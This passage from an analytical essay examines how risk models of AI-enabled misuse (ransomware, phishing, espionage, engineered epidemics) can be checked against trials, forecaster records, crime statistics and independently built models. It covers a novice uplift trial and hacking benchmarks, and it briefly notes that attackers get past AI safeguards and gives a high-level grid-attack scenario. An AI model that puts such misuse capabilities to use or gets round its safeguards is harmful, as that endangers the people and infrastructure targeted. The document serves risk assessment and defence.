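The forecasts were most clearly wrong about the people with AI. If 27% of such novices could complete the sequence, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about 0.3%. The median forecast for people without AI was not clearly wrong, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. An uplift factor of 2.3 lies inside the main result's interval, so the result does not exclude it either.

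Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst. That is right for the success rates, though the groups are small and the differences between them are not statistically significant. A modeller who multiplies a baseline by an uplift factor might still prefer the virologists. They were far too optimistic about novices in general, but their medians imply a factor of 1.3, which is close to the pooled estimate. (Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what individual virologists believed.) The ranking of forecasters can therefore depend on which quantity the modeller needs.

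Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science. If experts err in a consistent direction, modellers can correct for it, but they need more than one trial to know how large the correction should be.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, they told the forecasters the trial's result and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The forecasters had been wrong by a factor of five about novices with AI, but their median estimate for the outbreak fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. That may be reasonable, because novices are only one possible source of such an outbreak.

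The estimates also moved closer together, but this is weak evidence that they improved. The forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result, and seeing other people's answers tends to make people converge whether or not those answers are right.

The forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would complete the sequence in a repeat of the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. A trial of the same size could show that such a forecast was far too low, but could hardly confirm it. Researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group to reliably distinguish a 7% success rate from a 5% one.

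### Weighting experts by their answers

No trial will cover every input, so risk modellers will still rely on experts, and it would help to know which ones to trust. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a well-known procedure for this, called the classical model. Analysts ask each expert the questions they care about, plus some test questions whose answers the analysts already know or soon will. They then give more weight to the experts who did well on the test questions.

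For each quantity, the expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a value it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Over 20 test questions, the ranges should contain about one, nine, nine and one of the true answers.

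Suppose that for one expert the counts are two, eight, eight and two. To score calibration, the analyst calculates how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. With sᵢ for the observed shares, pᵢ for the expected ones and N for the number of questions, the analyst computes

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The sum comes to 1.8, which gives a score of about 0.62. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are so narrow that the counts are five, five, five and five, gets a sum of 20.4 and a score of about 0.00014.

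To get an expert's weight, the analyst multiplies this calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, which would probably happen to the overconfident expert here.

In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that had used the method. The questions that analysts care about rarely get answers, so Colson and Cooke used 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to judge the combined forecasts. On a measure that multiplies calibration by precision, weighting by performance beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from precision, as the weighted forecasts were considerably narrower but somewhat less well calibrated on the questions held back. That may be a poor tradeoff for catastrophes,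 because the *Reactor Safety Study* already gave ranges that were too narrow, and a method that narrows ranges further could make that mistake worse.

The record also shows only that experts who do well on some test questions do well on others from the same set. Whether this carries over to the question the analyst cares about depends on how similar that question is to the test questions, and it is hard to think of a test question that resembles an engineered epidemic.

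Murray and colleagues gave their experts some calibration exercises as practice, but their simulation weights every expert equally. They could have added test questions about ransomware, on which firms publish new figures every year.

Parry and colleagues ran a test similar to Cooke's. They scored the forecasters on 12 questions that the laboratory trial had answered and picked out the top fifth, who were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% among all 77 forecasters. Most of the disagreement remained, with the middle half of the top group's estimates running from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold range.

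### An experiment with planted errors

Murray and colleagues tested a reviewer instead of an estimator by hiding three false probabilities among the twelve in a ransomware scenario. They raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85% and of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, and cut the chance of collecting the victim's files from 90% to 25%.

The reviewer objected to all three estimates. He suggested about 60% for the first and said the second also felt a little high, but gave no number for it. He did not expect the third step to be much of an obstacle.

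The three errors largely offset one another. Together they multiply the attackers' overall success rate by 1.70 × 1.29 × 0.28, or about 0.61, and a discrepancy of that size would be almost impossible to see in records of ransomware losses. The experiment illustrates why it is worth checking the steps as well as the total.

This result is much weaker evidence of how reliable reviewers are. Three catches out of three are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a reviewer who notices only 37% of such errors. Murray and colleagues had also warned the reviewer they tested that the scenario might contain false values, which nobody does in an ordinary review. They do not publish his comments on the nine figures they left alone. If he objected to none of those, his performance was impressive, because someone who picked three of the twelve figures at random would find all three errors only once in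 220 attempts. If he also objected to six of those, his performance was unimpressive, because someone who picked nine at random would include all three errors 38% of the time.

Murray and colleagues counted an error as caught if the reviewer's view was closer to their original estimate than to the false one. The experiment therefore measures whether the reviewer agrees with them, and both could be wrong. For example, if a typical virologist in the survey by Parry and colleagues had seen the true success rate with AI, 5%, presented as an estimate, they would probably have objected that it was far too low. A better experiment would use several reviewers, give them no warning, report the false alarms and include some figures that researchers had measured but not yet published.

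### An indicator that arrived early

Risk models that use an intermediate indicator need experts to judge when AI will reach a given level on the indicator and how much the risk will rise when it does. In 2025, experts made both judgments about an engineered epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity was a 0.3% probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. The 22 leading generalist forecasters in the study gave similar answers.

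Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than they expected.

By the median expert's own figures, the estimated risk should then have been around 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues ran their survey later that year, the median forecast for a slightly broader kind of outbreak was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different panels, so the gap does not prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it does show how unstable such conditional estimates can be. A modeller who used the earlier survey's 1.5% would have reported a risk five times the later panel's median forecast.

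METR notes that o3 did better than 94% of virologists on a test of questions in their own specialties. Yet the laboratory trial found no detectable gain in how many novices finished when they used AI systems including o3. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be because experts write the questions in such tests in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Experts had underestimated how soon AI would pass the test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

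In a risk model, errors in these opposite directions could cancel out and leave a reasonable total even though the individual estimates were wrong. They also suggest that the link between indicator and harm is a weak part of the calculation, and the ransomware estimates depend on the same kind of link. Still, one trial with wide intervals doesn't show that the virology test is irrelevant to the risk, because people who already have some training may benefit more from the same AI.

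### Whether a good record carries over

The 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised gives a more direct look at forecasters' records, because the same people answered questions about the next few years and about the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

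Progress in AI surprised almost everyone. On four measures of AI performance, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists 24.6%. For one of these, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Each outcome by itself favours the specialists' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65, but this would be the right figure only if the outcomes were independent. Faster progress than expected would affect all four, so the combined factor is probably closer to two to four.

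The superforecasters did better on other subjects. In 2024, machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the specialists' 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Apparent skill on one subject may thus be a general habit of expecting little to change. That habit helped the superforecasters with carbon capture and the laboratory trial, and hurt them with AI benchmarks. The tournament's other results fit this explanation. Individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Yet someone who follows that rule will never predict a catastrophe. Scores on such questions reward low probabilities without showing whether they are still too high or already too low.

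The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks, including extinction. One explanation is that 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.15 in the data (0.3 × √0.25), which is easy to miss. The participants were also similarly accurate, which makes any correlation harder to find.

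Even a strong correlation would have shown only that accurate short-run forecasters tend to hold a certain view of extinction. One would still have to assume that whatever made them accurate about benchmarks and hydrogen prices also works for extinction, and only outcomes could test that assumption. So there is currently no evidence that skill on questions whose answers can be checked transfers to unprecedented events, and no proof that it doesn't. When the next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, researchers will be able to check whether accuracy over two or three years carries over to eight, which is the closest test available soon.

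The evidence better supports a more limited use of forecasting records. In the tournament, the median of many forecasts was clearly more accurate than the typical individual forecast, and specialists and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public. A modeller who needs the likely result of the next laboratory trial therefore has good reason to ask a group of tested forecasters and take the median. The same procedure can summarise opinion on the yearly probability of an engineered epidemic, but the forecasters' record does little to show how accurate that opinion is.

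## Checks against AI misuse already observed

Criminals already use AI, so modellers can compare some of their estimates with recorded harm as well as with trials. The records cover everyday crimes such as invoice fraud and ransomware, and some espionage. Modellers can't use them to directly test estimates for blackouts or epidemics, but if a method failed on common crimes, there would be little reason to trust its estimates for rare ones.

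### What a fair check requires

A retrospective check needs a dated prediction that nobody has since changed. Jackson and colleagues report broad agreement at their workshop that modellers should update a risk model when the evidence changes substantially, for example when a much more capable AI system comes out or someone documents a new kind of attack. Updating keeps the model useful, but a model that is updated after every surprise will always fit the past. Modellers should therefore archive each version and score the one that existed before the event.

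The outcome also has to mean the same thing throughout. Murray and colleagues mention Cl0p, a ransomware group once known for stealing victims' data and encrypting their systems, but which now increasingly only steals data. Their ransomware baseline covers only attacks that do both, so a gang that makes this switch drops out of the count even though its victims still lose money.

A change in the number of victims is hard to interpret without a count of attempts. Suppose AI lets a fraudster send ten times as many emails, each half as likely to succeed. The number of victims rises fivefold, and someone who counts only victims may conclude that AI has made the emails more convincing. Modellers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. Murray and colleagues distinguish a campaign, which may reach thousands of people, from an attack on one of them.

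The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without AI. If losses from a crime double in a year when they would have risen by 60% anyway, AI multiplied them by 2 / 1.6, or 1.25.

### The tenfold test

Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in losses, after which losses stay unchanged. This result would be strong evidence against the model. Suppose losses typically vary from year to year by a factor of about 1.5 (an invented figure). On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is then ln 10 / ln 1.5, or 5.7, standard deviations from no change, so ordinary variation could hardly hide it. A 20% increase is less than half a standard deviation from no change, so one year of data would provide almost no test of that prediction.

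The SaferAI risk models do not quite make such a prediction, however. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn readers not to treat them as a forecast. The estimates describe a world in which every attacker in the scenario has full use of the AI. If AI makes an attacker ten times as damaging, but only a share f of attackers use it that well, total losses are multiplied by

1 + 9f.

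With f at 3%, losses rise by only 27%, which could pass for an ordinary bad year.

To turn the estimates into a forecast, the modellers would have to publish a value for f. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get past an AI system's safeguards. They left it out because determined attackers can still do so with even the leading systems. But f also has to account for whether criminals who could use AI do so, and how well. It should multiply only the increase, as it does in the formula, because the old crimes continue with or without AI.

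### Which AI systems the estimates describe

The risk models give one estimate for the best AI of October 2025 and another for a system that solves every task in Cybench and BountyBench. To place a real system between these levels, Murray and colleagues rank the tasks from easiest to hardest, add up the ranks of those the system solved, and credit it with as many of the easiest tasks as fit within that total. In BountyBench, OpenAI's o3 had detected five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would take the sum past 113, so the rule credits o3 with the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

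Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall Cybench score places it at the 19th of 42 tasks, but counting only the tasks it solves reliably places it at the 11th. The human estimates for ransomware depend on a BountyBench task ranked 13th in one passage of the report and 16th in another. If 16th is right, the rule should have credited o3 with nothing harder than the third task. These choices matter for a retrospective check because a modeller who has already seen the losses can pick the level that fits them.

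The systems of 2026 are even harder to place on Cybench or BountyBench. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) collects published scores on four other hacking benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 93% on one of them, CVE-Bench, but only 25% on ExploitGym with a two-hour limit and 35% with six hours. The best AI is therefore near the maximum score on some hacking benchmarks and far from it on others, and nobody has a formula for converting these scores into Cybench or BountyBench scores.

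Researchers who still use Cybench score it differently. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, while *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) averages the results of three runs on 39 tasks. An AI system that solves a task in one run out of five would pass it 89% of the time under the first rule and average 0.2 points under the second. Even with ten attempts, three freely downloadable systems from 2025 solved only 17.5% to 27.5% of the tasks. Attackers who relied on such systems were therefore well below the October 2025 level, which assumes the best AI available.

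A table on Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page lists ten AI systems but gives results for only 28% of the possible pairs of system and task. Murray and colleagues use the hardest of the benchmark's three kinds of task, in which the AI must detect a flaw. The Stanford AI Lab reports that some agents were about equally good at exploiting flaws (40% to 67.5%) and repairing them (45% to 60%) in 2025, when the best score for detection was 12.5%.

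The best AI of 2026 is very probably above the October 2025 level, and may be at or near the top of Cybench. But these scores do not show whether it has reached the top of BountyBench's detection tasks, on which many of the risk models' factors depend. Loss figures for all of 2026 are not available yet either, since the FBI published its 2025 figures only in April 2026. For now, the only possible comparison is between 2025 losses and the October 2025 level, which describes AI that was available only in the last part of that year.

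### Phishing and invoice fraud

At the October 2025 level, the risk models show the largest proportional increase for phishing, because AI helps criminals research their targets and write personalised emails. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2025 (IC3, 2026). The SaferAI scenario, in which an amateur redirects a company's invoices, fits better under business email compromise, which accounted for 24,768 complaints. IC3 puts the losses at $3 billion, but this total covers crimes by both amateurs and professional gangs.

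Losses reported to the FBI across all types of crime rose by 26% to $20.9 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). In the formula above, a tenfold effect would produce this increase if 2.9% of criminals made full use of AI and nothing else changed, but the increase could also be ordinary growth.

In its report for 2025, the FBI included a section on AI for the first time. It covers 22,364 complaints and almost $893m in losses, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). Of those losses, $632m came from investment fraud and $30.3m from business email compromise (Security Point Break, 2026). Taken at face value, these figures mean that AI played a part in only 1% of losses from business email compromise, the crime that best matches SaferAI's phishing scenario, and that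 71% of AI-linked losses came from investment fraud, which none of the nine scenarios covers.

The FBI's figures on AI-linked complaints are doubtful, because a complaint counts only if it mentions AI. Victims are more likely to recognise AI in a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment than in an email about an invoice. The FBI says its figures may be too low. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that AI-linked cases made up only $632m of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud, and concludes that most victims cannot recognise AI. The low share could also mean that most of these fraudsters did not use AI.

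### Ransomware

Several data series on ransomware show conflicting trends. The FBI figures below come from TrendFlows, a website that summarises the bureau's report. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, and The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* give the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the share of victims who paid.

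| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the FBI | 3,156 | 3,611 | +14% |
| Losses in those complaints | $12.5m | $32.3m | +159% |
| Ransom payments worldwide | $892m | $820m | −8% |
| Share of victims who paid | 63.8% | 28.8% | −55% |
| Attacks that criminals claimed | not given | not given | about +50% |

(TrendFlows calls the rise in losses 259%, but the 2025 figure is 259% of the earlier one, so the increase is 159%.)

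The FBI's figure of $32m in losses from all ransomware covers only part of the total damage. It is less than a third of the $102m that Murray and colleagues estimate for one type of attack without AI. Most of their estimate is recovery costs, which victims may not know when they file a complaint.

The 8% fall in ransom payments probably results from comparing a revised total for 2024 with a first estimate for 2025. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813m, then raised it to $892m as it traced more payments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900m as it traces more payments for that year. Comparing the first estimate for each year gives a rise of 1%, as does comparing $892m with $900m. The revision also weakens the match with the ransomware baseline, which implies a total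 of about $600m. That is a third below the revised 2024 total, but only a quarter below the first estimate.

Total damage can rise even when ransom payments do not. The baseline's most likely values are a ransom of $165,000 and recovery costs of $650,000 per successful attack. If successful attacks rose by 50% while total ransoms fell by 8%, recovery costs would rise by 50% and total damage by 38%. A modeller who measured only ransom payments would report an 8% fall.

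Ransomware complaints to the FBI rose by 12% in 2024, from 2,825 in 2023. A crude estimate is that, without any new effect of AI, they would have risen by another 12% in 2025, to about 3,526, only 2% below the actual number. This suggests that any sudden effect of AI on complaints was small, though some criminals were already using AI in 2024, and few victims complain to the FBI.

Together, the series make a tenfold rise in overall ransomware in 2025 very unlikely, but they don't rule out a tenfold effect for the few gangs that may have used AI well. They also don't test a more unusual result from the SaferAI models, that the AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage to small companies but lowered it for large ones. A large company's ransom in these scenarios is about ten times a small company's, so a modest fall among large victims could hide a big rise among small ones in the total.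 Testing this result would require loss data broken down by victim size.

### Recorded cases of AI misuse

The espionage risk model also gives a lower risk with the AI of October 2025 than without it. The LLMs used to estimate its inputs lowered several factors slightly, on the rationale that AI tools would cause friction and might mislead highly skilled attackers. Together, these changes greatly reduced the total. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign whose operators had used its Claude models, which appears to refute this result.

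A single campaign that used AI is a weak check on the estimate. The scenario covers a leading state's best hackers, who use malware that rewrites itself to steal designs from a large aerospace and weapons contractor. The estimate is an average over all such operations, and one campaign is not enough to determine how much AI helped or how often it hindered other campaigns.

Murray and colleagues found that the LLM estimators often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. This is a better reason to distrust the estimate, because such ranges can lower an average even if AI has no effect. In the earlier example, a most likely value of 10 with limits of 1 and 40 gave a mean of 13.5. If an estimator keeps the 10 but sets the limits at 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10, an apparent reduction of 26%.

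Anthropic could report the campaign because the attackers used its own models. Like other developers, it can detect misuse on its own service but cannot see what attackers do with a competitor's system or with one they run on their own computers. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also worried that developers highlight their successes and leave out their failures. An increase in reported cases may reflect more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

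Incident databases, such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker, draw on a wider range of sources. But according to Jackson and colleagues, their records often show only that an incident occurred, not which tools or AI capabilities were involved, and damage figures vary widely between sources. It is also hard to tell how much the AI contributed to an incident and how much its user did. A modeller can count the entries but can rarely use them to check a particular step in a model.

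Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) used the largest collection, which has more than 12,000 cases from Google's threat intelligence group and the security firm Mandiant. Murray and colleagues call these cases "real-world AI-powered cyber incidents" in one paper and instances of attempted AI use in the other. The difference is important because an attacker who asks an AI system for help may get none, or may never attack anyone.

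Rodriguez and colleagues used the cases to choose representative types of attack. They then asked experts which steps took at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and measured how far AI reduced the resources those steps required. The cases are suitable for choosing attack types because they show what attackers try to do with AI. Testing a predicted success rate would also require the outcomes of the attempts and a comparison with similar attackers who worked without AI. Without that comparison, a 5% success rate among the 12,000 attempts could mean that AI had raised the rate from 2% or lowered it from 10%.

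### When incidents go unreported

Suppose a risk model predicts an average of ten AI-assisted attacks of a certain kind in a year, and the databases contain three. If the attacks are independent of one another, the probability of exactly k of them is

λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!,

where λ is the predicted average. With λ at 10, the probabilities for zero, one, two and three attacks add up to about 1%, so the model appears to be wrong. But if only 30% of attacks reach a database, the expected number of entries is 10 × 0.3, or three, and the chance of three or fewer is about 65%. The evidence against the model has disappeared, although the record is the same.

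The record shows only the product of the number of attacks and the share that people report. Three entries are equally consistent with three attacks that were all reported, ten with a reporting rate of 30%, or 30 with a rate of 10%. More years of data make the estimate of this product more precise but do not separate the two numbers. A change in the reporting rate also looks like a change in crime. If the share of fraud victims who recognise AI and mention it rises from 10% to 20%, the FBI's count of AI-linked complaints will double even if criminals' behaviour does not change.

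Analysts can estimate the reporting rate by comparing two databases of attacks. Suppose one contains 30 attacks and the other contains 20, and six attacks appear in both. The first database contains six of the second one's 20 attacks, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all attacks, there were about 100. This assumes that an attack in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. In practice, famous attacks tend to appear in both, which makes the estimated total too low. The method also fails for attacks that no database could include, such as espionage the victim never noticed.

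### The disappearing baseline

Murray and colleagues base their estimates of crime without AI mostly on statistics from the preceding two or three years, before many attackers had adopted it. Such a baseline goes out of date even if nobody uses AI. In 2022, 78.9% of ransomware victims paid, compared with 28.8% in 2025. A modeller who kept the 2022 share would expect 2.7 times as many payments per attack as victims made in 2025. If AI had increased the number of attacks by the same factor, the number of payments would match the old baseline, and AI would seem to have had no effect.

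The alternative is to compare attacks with and without AI in the same year, but this requires knowing which attacks used AI. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, and half the attacks that investigators classify as unassisted did in fact use AI. The supposedly unassisted attacks then succeed 15% of the time, and the measured uplift is a factor of 1.33 instead of 2. As more attackers use AI without leaving a trace, the measured uplift shrinks towards 1, even though AI still doubles the success rate.

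Jackson and colleagues expect that trials with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to estimate uplift. But the comparison group in such trials may change over time. Hackers who have always worked with AI might do worse without it than hackers did before AI existed, which would make the measured uplift larger than the actual change in hackers' performance since then.

### From common crimes to rare ones

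Even perfect records of common crimes would leave estimates for catastrophes largely untested. Suppose two risk models make identical predictions about ransomware, with expected damage of $102 million a year. The second model also includes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a power grid attack that costs $100 billion. This adds $100 million to the expected yearly damage, almost doubling the total. But even if the second model is right, there is only about a 1% chance that such an attack would occur within ten years and provide evidence to distinguish the two models.

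Analysts can try to estimate the probability of very large attacks by extrapolating from the sizes of common ones. With one standard kind of fat tail, the probability that an attack costs more than x times the smallest recorded amount is x^(−α), where α describes how quickly large losses become rare. Suppose analysts estimate from thousands of cases that α is between 1.1 and 1.3. The probability of a loss more than 10,000 times the smallest is then between 1 in 158,000 and 1 in 25,000, a sixfold range. That estimate would be useful if the largest attacks came from the same process as the rest.

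In the SaferAI scenario for a large power company, state hackers get from the company's office network into the systems that control the grid. On a signal, their software opens the breakers at about 30 substations, and around a million customers lose power. Records of invoice fraud provide no evidence about whether attackers can get from the office network into the control systems, or about when a government would order them to do so.

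Attacks that nobody has attempted may have no baseline to multiply. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers targeting the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If the number of attempts without AI is zero, any multiple of it is also zero. Ransomware records might one day show that AI triples the number of attacks, but a modeller would still have to estimate from scratch how many amateurs would attack the plant.

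## Comparison with independently built models

Records of common crimes don't test estimates for blackouts and epidemics, but a second team can always model the same catastrophe and compare its total with the first team's. Jackson and colleagues recommend this, arguing that confidence should rise when risk models built on different assumptions give similar results, and that different results help show which assumptions matter most.

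### When agreement counts as evidence

Matching totals from two risk models are good evidence only if the totals would probably have differed had both models been wrong. Suppose each of two teams has a 30% chance of missing the main route to a catastrophe. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 9% of the time. But if they read the same reports and consult the same people, the second team may miss the route nearly every time the first does. The chance that both miss it then stays close to 30%, and the second model adds very little evidence.

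The same problem affects averages. If n models have errors of similar size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the average of all n is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. For nine models with a correlation of 0.7, this is 9 / 6.6, or about 1.4. Adding more models hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1 / 0.7, or 1.43.

Across SaferAI's nine models of different attacks, Murray and colleagues report that AI helps attackers most with three of the 14 MITRE tactics: getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage. The nine models don't confirm this pattern independently, because the LLM Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates for most of them, and they share a structure and two benchmarks. The pattern may partly reflect how that LLM answers questions about hacking.

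Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. If two models' total probabilities of catastrophe differ by a factor of 100, at least one is off by a factor of ten or more, whether or not the teams shared data. The gap therefore sets a minimum for the larger error, but models with similar totals can both be far off.

### Separate teams in software and chemical safety

Computer scientists have tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently. Some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the programs vote on each answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs for the same missile-defence problem, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct more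 than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if they had failed independently.

Some students had made the same mistake. Others had made different mistakes that caused errors on the same unusual inputs, because parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Risk modellers who never speak to one another may likewise get the same estimates wrong, such as how many people will take up a new kind of crime.

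In chemical safety, separate teams did not even agree about the risks of the same plant. In the late 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy had eleven teams assess an ammonia storage plant. About ten years later, seven teams assessed another ammonia plant in a project called ASSURANCE. In both exercises, the teams' estimates of how often a particular accident would happen sometimes differed by several powers of ten. When two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one is off by a factor of more than 30. These teams worked in an established field and could study the plant's design. AI risk modellers have no such plant to study, so they have little reason to expect a smaller spread.

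The organisers could have narrowed the spread by giving every team the same table of failure rates, but this would have made the estimates more accurate only if the table was right. The same problem affects another proposal by Jackson and colleagues, that AI risk modellers share standard components, such as a common list of attack steps. Sharing saves work and makes models easier to compare, but an error in a shared component affects every model that uses it. Teams could avoid much of this problem by making their own estimates and sharing only definitions, so that their totals refer to the same event.

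### Human experts and LLM estimators

For AI misuse, the closest comparison so far is between human and LLM estimates for the same risk model. Murray and colleagues compared the nine human experts' estimates for the ransomware model with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its five personas. The LLM estimates for the probabilities of individual steps were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. The LLM estimates for quantities, such as the number of groups, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

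The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds. Both groups were told the baseline for each step, and AI would normally raise it, but not above 100%. For a step with a baseline of 60%, this leaves a range of 40 percentage points. If nine people and five LLM personas all picked numbers at random from that range, the two groups' averages would typically differ by about five points, which is roughly 6%. The experts presumably did better than guess, but the 6% figure cannot show it. (The comparison does leave out the steps with a baseline of 85% or more, where agreement would have been even easier.)

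The disagreement on quantities has a large effect on the total because the quantities are multiplied. If two of them are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of what it would have been, which alone could account for the more than tenfold gap between the human and LLM estimates of the increase in total risk. A tenfold gap in the increase can also come from a much smaller gap in the total. If the baseline is $100m a year, totals of $300m from the humans and $120m from the LLM estimators differ by a factor of 2.5, but the increases, $200m and $20m, differ by a factor of ten.

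The human estimates are not a firm standard either. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) revisits an earlier study led by Murray, in which two panels of human experts estimated the chance that an attacker with AI would succeed in developing malware. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were within five points of one panel's, so they must have been at least 11 points away from the other's.

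### Two LLMs and one ambiguous question

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, using five personas per model. The personas gave estimates, received a summary of the group's answers and estimated again. The table gives the median final estimates for AI that can solve even the hardest of the chosen tasks. The last row is the product of the two medians, so it is only a rough guide.

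| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| All attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two LLMs differ by a factor of 19 on the total number of attempts, so at least one is off by a factor of more than four. Both cited the same limits on the growth of crime, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so their written reasons do not explain the gap. The table also shows that modellers cannot apply a standard correction to LLM estimates. Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the human experts in the SaferAI study, whereas Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave much higher ones here.

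The two LLMs gave similar estimates of the ransom size, but these differed from the human experts' estimates. The experts' worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay, and that those who pay give an average of $550,000. The average over all victims is therefore $165,000. The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five personas on each LLM started from $165,000. One of the remaining personas, on Opus 4.1, first estimated $575,000 for the least capable AI, then lowered its estimate to $275,000 after the summary showed that the first was unusually high. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, every persona's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

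The lower figure is exactly 70% below the higher one, which matches the largest gap that Murray and colleagues found between their LLM estimators and the human experts. This may be a coincidence, but the same ambiguity could explain that gap too. The humans may also have misread the question. The ransomware baseline uses $165,000 per successful attack, so a modeller who replaced it with $550,000 would make ransoms 3.3 times larger even if AI had no effect on them.

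### How independent LLM estimators are

Several personas on one LLM are not independent experts. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same LLM differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different LLMs differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen the summary, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4. The procedure therefore produces most of the final agreement within a panel. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between LLMs.

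Two LLMs from different companies are more independent than two personas, but their developers train them on much of the same public text. Lorenz and Fritz tested two such LLMs on another subject by repeating a 2019 survey in which Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, both LLMs gave about 65 mm, roughly half the specialists' median of 120 mm. Nobody knows yet which estimate is closer, but without the specialists' answers, readers could easily have mistaken the LLMs' agreement for confirmation of their estimate.

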